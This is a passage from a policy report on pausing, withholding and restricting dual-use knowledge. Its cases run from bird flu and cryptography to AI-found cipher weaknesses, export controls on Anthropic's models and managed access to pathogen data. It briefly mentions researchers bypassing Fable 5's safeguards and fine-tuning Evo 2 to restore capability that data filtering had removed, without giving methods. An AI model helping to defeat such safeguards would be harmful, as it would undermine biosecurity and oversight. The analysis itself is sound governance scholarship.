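|---|---|---|---|
| Capable laboratories | Few, and known to one another | Many, including fertility clinics | None yet |
| Dependence on public funds | High | Low; private money is enough | High so far |
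| Commercial stakes | Low | Moderate and rising | Low for organisms, real for molecules |
| Clarity of the line | Clear list of experiments | Clear: no pregnancy | Clear for organisms, disputed for ribosomes |
| Agreed end | Review within a year | Two conditions, no judge | None unless evidence reassures |

Recombinant DNA had all five conditions in its favour. Its timing was lucky, because the Asilomar participants could still say that the technique had no practical application, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech only a year later. Heritable editing had little in its favour except a clear line, which did not deter a man who had his own funds and wanted to be first. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most.

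An agreed end to the pause probably matters less for mirror life than it did in 1974, because few people now want to make a mirror organism. Berg's colleagues wanted to resume their experiments, as did the virologists who paused their work on bird flu in 2012. The weak point for mirror life is where to draw the line on research. If drug companies come to depend on mirror ribosomes, they will have more money at stake in the step where many scientists would most like to stop.

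### Calls to pause frontier AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had registered a new AI company, xAI, that month.

The institute appealed again in October 2025, this time for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. The gene-editing summit set almost the same two conditions in 2015, and again the statement named nobody to judge whether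 they had been met.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case for stopping the development of more capable AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody can be sure what goals a model will end up with, because developers train models instead of designing them piece by piece. They also argue that if a system more capable than people had the wrong goals, people couldn't try again. The argument resembles the one about mirror life, where the first success might be irreversible. Yudkowsky and Soares want an enforced international ban because they expect a voluntary one to fail.

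Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see less danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as institutions slowly adopt it, which leaves time to adapt. They fear that restricting who may build AI would concentrate power, and they prefer to make society more resilient. Rapid progress in AI models does not refute them, because their claim is about adoption. But slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for institutions to change.

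Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the danger more seriously but still rejects a halt. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if companies in all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. His company would lose heavily from a halt, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong. Other opponents object that a pause would delay medical and scientific benefits. Some add that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so models might improve suddenly once it ended.

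On the five conditions, frontier AI looks more like heritable editing than like recombinant DNA. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, which makes a pause easier to agree. But open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026, so a six-month pause by the leaders alone would have given followers time to catch up. Most of the money is private, so no funder has the power over AI companies that NIH had over biologists, and the commercial stakes are far higher than in any of the biological cases.

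It is also hard to define which AI models a pause should cover. There was no agreed way to measure whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4". Regulators could limit the computing power used in training, but developers need less of it each year to reach the same ability, so any fixed limit would gradually allow more capable models.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. If his rivals feel the same way, they face an assurance problem, which a joint pause can solve. But he would need evidence, checked by outsiders, that the others had stopped training, and another open letter would not provide it.

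## Review and withholding of results before publication

A pause stops an experiment before anyone knows its result. Once there is a result, the people who have it must decide how much to disclose, to whom and when. They can publish everything, or redact the paper so that it gives the conclusion without the data or methods needed to reproduce it. They can delay publication until a defence is ready, or privately tell the people who can fix the problem. A government can also classify the result, which makes it a crime for officials and contractors who see it to pass it on.

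Redaction and delay are easiest to justify when they have a clear purpose and end point. In 2013 researchers in California reported an apparently new type of botulinum toxin but left out its genetic sequence, because they believed that no available antitoxin would work against it. Tests later showed that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence became public.

The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which excludes most university discoveries. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In March 1979 a federal judge relied on that law to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information.

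### Coordinated disclosure

Software companies and security researchers have the most practice at telling the right people before publishing. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a fix and sends it to users, and the finder then publishes the details. A deadline stops the maker from stalling. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, normally gives a maker 90 days. If the fix comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it.

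Secrecy is harder to keep when many products share a flaw. Early in 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American researcher, found a weakness in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The main makers of the affected software worked together in secret and released their fixes on the same day, 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until he explained it at a conference in August. One of them publicly guessed it anyway, and on 21 July a security company accidentally posted the explanation. The details had stayed secret for months while few people knew the flaw existed, but they came out only 13 days after it was announced.

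Governments increasingly want early notice too. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. That December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, which had told an American software foundation about a serious flaw without promptly telling the ministry. Since September 2026, European Union rules have given makers 24 hours to report flaws that attackers are already using. A government that hears early can warn its hospitals and power companies, but its spies can also exploit the flaw before other countries have a fix.

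### Cryptography, 1977–1985

Until the 1970s, most serious research on cryptography was secret government work. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, a related system that websites still use. The publication of this work worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, because foreign governments could adopt the methods.

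In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose journals and conferences carried much of this work. He warned that American law treated cryptography as a weapon, so publishing a paper or presenting it to foreigners without a licence might be illegal. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later agreed.

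The IEEE told authors that they were responsible for obeying the law. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, because a prosecution would have hurt the students more. MIT stopped sending copies of the RSA paper to people who had requested it, but resumed some months later. The government prosecuted nobody. In 1978 lawyers at the Justice Department advised the White House that this kind of licence requirement for scientists' publications would violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

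NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. At his urging, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, which proposed a voluntary trial in 1981. Authors would send NSA their manuscripts before publication, and the agency could ask for changes or a delay. If they disagreed, either side could consult a five-member committee. NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and authors could publish against its advice. One member of the study group, George Davida, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would damage the field. In 1978 the government had briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his patent applications.

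Some authors sent in papers, and NSA asked for changes to only a few. The scheme faded over the following decade, mainly because authors had little reason to use it and could ignore the result. It also covered only Americans. In 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on an invention by Shamir and two colleagues, who had done the work in Israel and already lectured on it abroad. The government withdrew the order within days. In 1989 NSA objected to the publication of a paper by a Xerox researcher. Somebody then passed the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

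A wider dispute about Soviet access to American science produced a more lasting rule. A National Academy panel reported in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the sensitive technology that reached the Soviet Union. In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, the government was to use classification if national security required control, and otherwise to leave research unrestricted as far as possible. Existing laws, including export laws, still applied.

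The directive protected scientists from vague official pressure, but it provided no option between open publication and secrecy. For cryptography, openness was probably the better choice. British government mathematicians had invented public-key cryptography a few years before the Americans and kept it secret until 1997, but the secrecy delayed its public use very little. The public version later made online banking and shopping possible. The NSA's fear was also reasonable, since encryption did make foreign messages harder to read.

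### Bird flu, 2011–2013

The lack of a middle option became a serious problem in 2011. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led separate teams that studied whether the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals, and each team made a form that could. NIH had funded both projects as unclassified research. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September, before any security body had reviewed them, and submitted a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

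The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the US panel that grew out of the Fink committee's proposal, reviewed both manuscripts. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never asked for this before, and it could not require the journals to comply. The journals were willing to consider redaction, but they wanted the government to set up a way to share the full papers with scientists and health officials who had a legitimate need for them.

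Nobody managed to build a system for sharing withheld details only with approved people. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, and the list could easily have included hundreds of people in dozens of countries. Someone would then have had to check them and stop them passing on copies. American officials also found legal obstacles. Freedom-of-information law made it hard for the government to keep unclassified details confidential, and export law complicated sending them abroad.

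In February 2012, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, mostly flu researchers and public health officials, along with funders and journal editors. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, because they saw no practical way to share the details selectively. They also argued that the results could help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Countries where the virus was circulating, such as Indonesia and Vietnam, had supplied samples to foreign laboratories. Withholding the findings from those countries could have discouraged them from supplying more.

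The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. Members said that the authors had explained their work more clearly, that there was new information about the benefits and risks, and that redaction had failed in practice. The US government had also just issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome and had not given enough time to people who saw greater danger.

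The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*, an American journal. European law exempts basic scientific research, but Dutch officials said this work went beyond that. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April. Kawaoka faced no equivalent demand for his similar paper, which *Nature* published in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Erasmus still challenged the licence requirement, and in September 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientific paper needs an export licence.

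Meanwhile, in January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause experiments of this kind for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them. The pause lasted a year, until the scientists declared it over in January 2013 for laboratories in countries that had settled their safety rules. Laboratories with US funding waited for new US guidelines. As with recombinant DNA, leaders of the field started the pause and largely decided when to end it.

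The pause did not settle whether the experiments were worth doing, and Gillum and colleagues describe a continuing dispute. Critics argue that researchers could get many of the same benefits by studying less hazardous substitutes. Virologists reply that substitutes often fail to show how the real virus spreads or survives.

An American agency funded Fouchier's research, a Dutch laboratory carried it out and an American journal wanted to publish it. The US board could advise, the Dutch government could require a licence and WHO could host a meeting, but no institution could make a decision that bound everyone involved. Even with such a decision, redaction would have required a way to get the full papers to the right people. The months of withholding led to better rules, but no new defence against the virus depended on the delay.

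### Weaknesses found by AI, 2026

The same problem arose again in cryptography in 2026, after AI models became able to find flaws in the mathematics underlying cryptographic methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a method for proving who sent a message. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a post-quantum standard, meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but Anthropic's model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

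Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, shared advance copies with the US government and industry, and published it in full on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum, the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours later, having had weeks to check the mathematics. Anthropic also published an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, but the attack did not affect the full cipher. Publication was an easy choice because neither result endangered a system in use. Anthropic raised the harder question of what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that endangered one.

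In November Anthropic briefly delayed publishing a theoretical quantum attack on problems related to lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. It gave the results on 16 November to several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body that advises on disclosure, and published them on 30 November. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, counted 21 members from the United States, Europe and Asia, all serving in a personal capacity, and found no statement that the group had formal authority. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG judged that the attack would need far too many computing resources to threaten the current standards, and advised organisations to keep adopting them.

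The paper's title leaked even during this two-week period of secrecy. One of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed posted a cryptographic hash of the title, a fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts that another person used AI models to guess titles until one matched the hash.

On 2 December, a joint statement published by NSA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The statement named no algorithms and said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Eight large technology companies backed the government's call the same day.

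Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a statement published by Anthropic (2026) that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the flaws did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and exact discovery dates, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

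### What outsiders could learn

Britain heard about the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about the discoverers to the NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. It is not publicly known which other governments the United States briefed.

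A government without a briefing still knew the most useful fact, that it should move to the public post-quantum standards. But it could not check the claim, tell which systems to replace first, or judge how much of its older encrypted traffic was at risk. New encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already copied, and Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later.

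Outsiders tried to infer what was withheld from hints. NSA's guidance told operators to remove several cryptographic methods and suggested larger versions of others as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred that an ordinary computer could probably attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much web traffic, but this remains a guess. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance did not say the listed methods had become weaker, and that none of them was approved for those sensitive networks anyway. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that both elliptic-curve systems and RSA were affected. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA.

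The gaps also caused confusion. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) tied the warning to the lattice papers, but British officials and the companies soon denied the link. Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, fell sharply in price, according to the cryptocurrency news site Bloomingbit. Tsai also cites a report that four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses within hours of the government's warning. The timing suggests the owners were reacting to the news, though they may have had other reasons.

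### Who should know

The companies defended their search for weaknesses by citing *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is strong for mathematics, where rediscovery needs no laboratory. But it only supports doing the research and does not settle who should receive the results. A search for weaknesses also produces findings that a spy or a careless employee can pass on.

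Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that so few people control the information. He understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, published only a short statement that named no algorithms. Soghoian fears that panic will push organisations into rushed, expensive upgrades. He also asks whether NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had been exploiting them. There is no public evidence that it did, but an agency that breaks codes has a conflict of interest in deciding when to reveal that a code is weak. Soghoian wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions, and thinks the US process for disclosing flaws favours secrecy.

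Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes requires waiting. This is persuasive for withholding the attack method, but less so for withholding the names of the affected algorithms once outsiders can make plausible guesses from official guidance and hints from briefed executives. Naming the algorithms would still help attackers concentrate their efforts, but it would also help defenders decide what to replace first.

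How long the results can stay secret matters more than whether it was right to withhold them in December. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on cybersecurity tests. Other developers may take longer to catch up in finding new mathematics, and the closed models involved are not yet public. Britain and the United States have both set deadlines of around 2030 for moving their most important systems to new methods, so if other laboratories can find the weaknesses within a year or two, many organisations will still be using the old methods. NIST has said it will set a faster timetable.

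| Case | Who decided | How long the details stayed secret | Was there a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography, 1977–1985 | Authors, with optional advice from NSA | Usually no time; months for a few papers | No way to keep foreign messages readable once the methods were public |
| Bird flu, 2011–2012 | Journals and authors, with advice from a US board and WHO, and a Dutch licence | Four to six months after the board's request | Partial: surveillance, drugs and vaccines |
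| AI-found weaknesses, 2026 | Two companies and the US government | Still secret in early December, with no announced end | Yes, but replacing old systems takes years |

Withholding is easiest to defend in the 2026 case because every month of secrecy gives people time to install a working fix. It was also easier to arrange because both companies were American and reported to the same government. A Chinese company that found the same weaknesses would have no reason to tell the NSA and might tell its own government first. The arrangement still lacks a publication deadline and a finder who can go public if others stall, both of which are ordinary parts of coordinated disclosure. CIRG, which has members on three continents, could help judge when the details no longer need to be withheld, but only if the companies and the US government show it the findings and let it publish its conclusion.

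## Limits on who may receive data, models and know-how

The bird flu papers appeared in full partly because nobody had a way to send the details only to the scientists who needed them. The two main ways to limit who receives such material are export control and managed access. Export control laws require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad or share them with foreign nationals, so they restrict recipients mainly by country. Managed access gives data or tools only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked, with stricter checks for riskier material.

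Export control is mostly a defence against other states and does not cover a citizen who plans harm at home. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the sender was an American working in a US Army laboratory, and a nationality test would have cleared him. Managed access is better suited to stopping lone attackers, although an employed anthrax researcher would have passed most identity checks too. Managed access is weaker against governments, because a state weapons programme can give its scientists real jobs, publications and a plausible project. The Soviet Union ran much of its germ weapons work through Biopreparat, an organisation that also made civilian medicines.

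### How export control treats knowledge

In the United States, the Commerce Department keeps a list of dual-use goods, software and technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Emailing a controlled design abroad is an export, and explaining it to a colleague in the same building can be one too. Under the "deemed export" rule, described in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Releases to lawful permanent residents of the United States are exempt from this rule. European Union law has no direct equivalent, and its controls depend on whether the information leaves EU territory.

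A separate, stricter law covers military technology. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of breaking it, partly for letting graduate students from China and Iran work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project.

Most university science is exempt from these controls. The American dual-use rules don't apply to information that is already public, or to the results of fundamental research that scientists are free to publish and intend to. A university can lose the second exemption by letting a sponsor decide what its scientists may publish. The exemption covers only knowledge, so a laboratory still needs a licence to send a listed pathogen abroad.

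The exemption for published information leaves the riskier way of sharing a dangerous finding less controlled. A company scientist may need a licence to send a controlled method to one trusted colleague abroad, but usually needs none to publish it for anyone to read. The Dutch licence for the bird flu paper was an exception.

### The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

One country's refusal achieves little if the buyer can go to another supplier, so exporting countries try to keep similar control lists. In the early 1980s Iraq made chemical weapons with materials and equipment bought partly from Western firms, and used them against Iran. In response, Australia convened other exporting countries in 1985. The resulting Australia Group now includes the European Union and 42 countries, among them the United States, Japan, South Korea and India. China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Israel,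 Brazil and South Africa are not members, though some, including China, have national controls that resemble the group's.

The group's lists cover ingredients for chemical weapons, pathogens and toxins that affect people, animals or crops, and equipment that could produce either kind of weapon. They also cover related software and know-how, but exempt public information and basic research. Each member decides on licences under its own law. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale, and have agreed not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting the country that refused it. This stops a buyer refused by one member from turning to another, but it doesn't cover suppliers outside the group.

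The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, serves a similar purpose for conventional weapons and dual-use goods such as advanced electronics, lasers and encryption products. It replaced a Cold War body in which any member could veto another's sale to the Soviet bloc, a power Wassenaar's members do not have. The arrangement has 42 members, including Russia but not China.

Neither body has inspectors or can punish a member that ignores its lists. Both change their lists by consensus, a particular problem for Wassenaar because Russia is a member and can block changes. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members stopped waiting for agreement on some new technologies. In 2024 they adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment.

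Rules set by consensus are also slow to correct. In 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to control software for breaking into computers, along with the know-how to develop it. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered the ordinary cross-border reports of software flaws that coordinated disclosure depends on. Members did not exempt such reports until December 2017.

It is hard to say how much either arrangement has prevented, because nobody records the purchases that weapons makers gave up. The lists are most likely to help with specialised equipment that few companies make and that customs officers can see. They are less likely to help with knowledge, which can come from many sources and which customs officers cannot see, as the US government found when it tried to apply export controls to an AI model.

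### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic has already practised a form of managed access. On 9 June 2026 it released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

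On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the company now needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. Just Security, an American law journal, notes that the department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

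Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and objected to recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

The government's stated reason was national security. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that hostile states or criminals could use the model for cyberattacks. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the reported weakness exposed only minor software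 flaws, which other public models could also find. In later tests, Anthropic found the same flaws with several weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld an ability that foreigners already had. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the government had assessed the risk itself. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

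On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from needing a licence to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered a list of organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the list comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

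The version with fewer safeguards thus became available again first. For those users, the government had largely replaced its nationality test with one based on employer and purpose. An Indian engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while an American member of the public could use neither model. Nationality still mattered for organisations, since Anthropic's international partners had to wait.

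The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a further safeguard against the reported weakness. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Just before the episode, a US executive order had set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release.

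### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal objection is that a person who sends a question to an AI model and reads the reply receives no technology, because the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered such access.

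Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. On 23 June an American legal-technology company, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to strike the order down, as The Next Web (2026) reports. The company had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada.

The government could argue that access amounts to a transfer because it lets rivals distil the model. The counterargument in the Harvard Law Review is that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some of a model's answers could be controlled know-how, for instance if they helped someone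 build a tool for cyberattacks. That would support blocking those answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign users only if the model's safeguards could not block such answers.

The clearest candidate for export control is sending the model weights themselves abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models. Open-weight models were exempt. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it.

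The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. A closed model has one, the developer's servers, and Anthropic shut off both models within hours. But the company had no reliable way to tell its users apart by nationality. Even a perfect nationality check would have delayed excluded users' access to similar capabilities by only months if open-weight models kept following closed ones as closely as they had recently.

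### What allies concluded

Allied governments and companies lost access along with everyone else. At a G7 summit in France the following week, Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. The German economist Clemens Fuest, quoted by DW, estimates that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure and the United States 75%.

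The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* treats the shutdown as proof that an American "kill switch" is a real threat, and calls for greater European autonomy. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that officials were not trying to cut Europe off and had used the only legal tool immediately available. The commentary is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too, but European buyers still have to plan for losing access, whatever the reason.

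Limits on access may weaken coordination, because a government that fears losing access has a reason to build its own frontier models or rely on open-weight ones. If many governments chose open-weight models, more AI use would take place where no developer can check the users.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Biologists have proposed sorting recipients by purpose from the start. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues set out five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank data by what an AI model could learn from it. They published a version of the proposal in *Science* in 2026. The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

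| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics survive, cross between species or escape detection | Accredited identity |
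| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

For levels 3 and 4, the data would stay inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved researchers run their own programs. Staff check all results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patients' records without taking copies. A system for pathogen data would also have to stop researchers from taking away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. Training a large AI model needs far more computing power than a typical health study, so Bloomfield and colleagues want a publicly funded shared platform.

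In the United States, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective definitions, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, because scientists have complained that committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months and seem arbitrary. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants, but would apply only to newly created data.

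Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories preliminary. The scheme assumes that a model can predict a trait well, such as how easily a virus spreads, only if it has data on that trait. They acknowledge that several models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If future models can infer dangerous traits from sequences, which are mostly at level 1, the strict controls on levels 3 and 4 would protect much less. Some of the proposed security tools are also immature. For example, nobody can yet reliably keep a hidden identifying mark in biological data after others edit it.

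### What happens when a model never sees virus data

Developers have already tested part of this idea by leaving virus data out of the training data for openly released models. EvolutionaryScale left it out of the open version of ESM3, a model trained on proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations fell substantially for viral proteins and barely changed for others. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, left out viruses that infect complex organisms. Its performance on human viruses fell too, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

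Both models have open weights, so researchers could train them further on the data that had been left out. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) did this with Evo 2, using publicly available data about human viruses. Its performance rose modestly, even on viruses missing from the added data. But one of the improvements was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and a specialised tool still did better on the one practical task they tried. They tested the model's predictions about viruses but not its ability to design one. They also withheld their code and some of their methods because of the information hazard.

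Black and colleagues could not tell how much of Evo 2's lost ability had come back, because they had no version trained on virus data from the start. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, made that comparison in an older family of protein models, ESM-2, by training versions with and without virus data. Leaving the data out lowered performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and had little effect on other proteins. Adding the data back restored nearly all of the lost performance. One virus family accounted for most of the drop, so the average is a poor guide to any particular virus.

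These experiments are good evidence that data affects what a biological model can do. They are also evidence against relying on developers to leave data out, because that protection lasts only until someone with the data adds it back. This strengthens the case for controlling access to the data itself, but the data that restored performance was already public. Leaving data out also has a drawback, as Black and colleagues point out, because a model with little knowledge of viruses may be less useful for designing vaccines.

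### Managed access to biological AI tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, proposes a similar scheme for finished AI tools, with four levels of risk. The lowest level would include a tool that only predicts whether two proteins will bind to each other, and the highest would include one trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory results.

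| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's system |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project | Identified, legitimate users with a reason |

The conditions for hosted use are one step less strict because the developer can watch for unusual requests and cut off a user's access. Hosting also helps scientists who lack the computers or programming skill to run a model themselves.

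The lightest check requires an email address or telephone number and a link to a suitable institution. A person who must show a reason for using a tool might have a video call or present an identity document, and would also need some sign of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications. The strictest check also requires evidence of the project, such as a grant. Carter and Butchello adapted these steps from those used by companies that make DNA to order, which ask for even more when an order resembles part of a pathogen.

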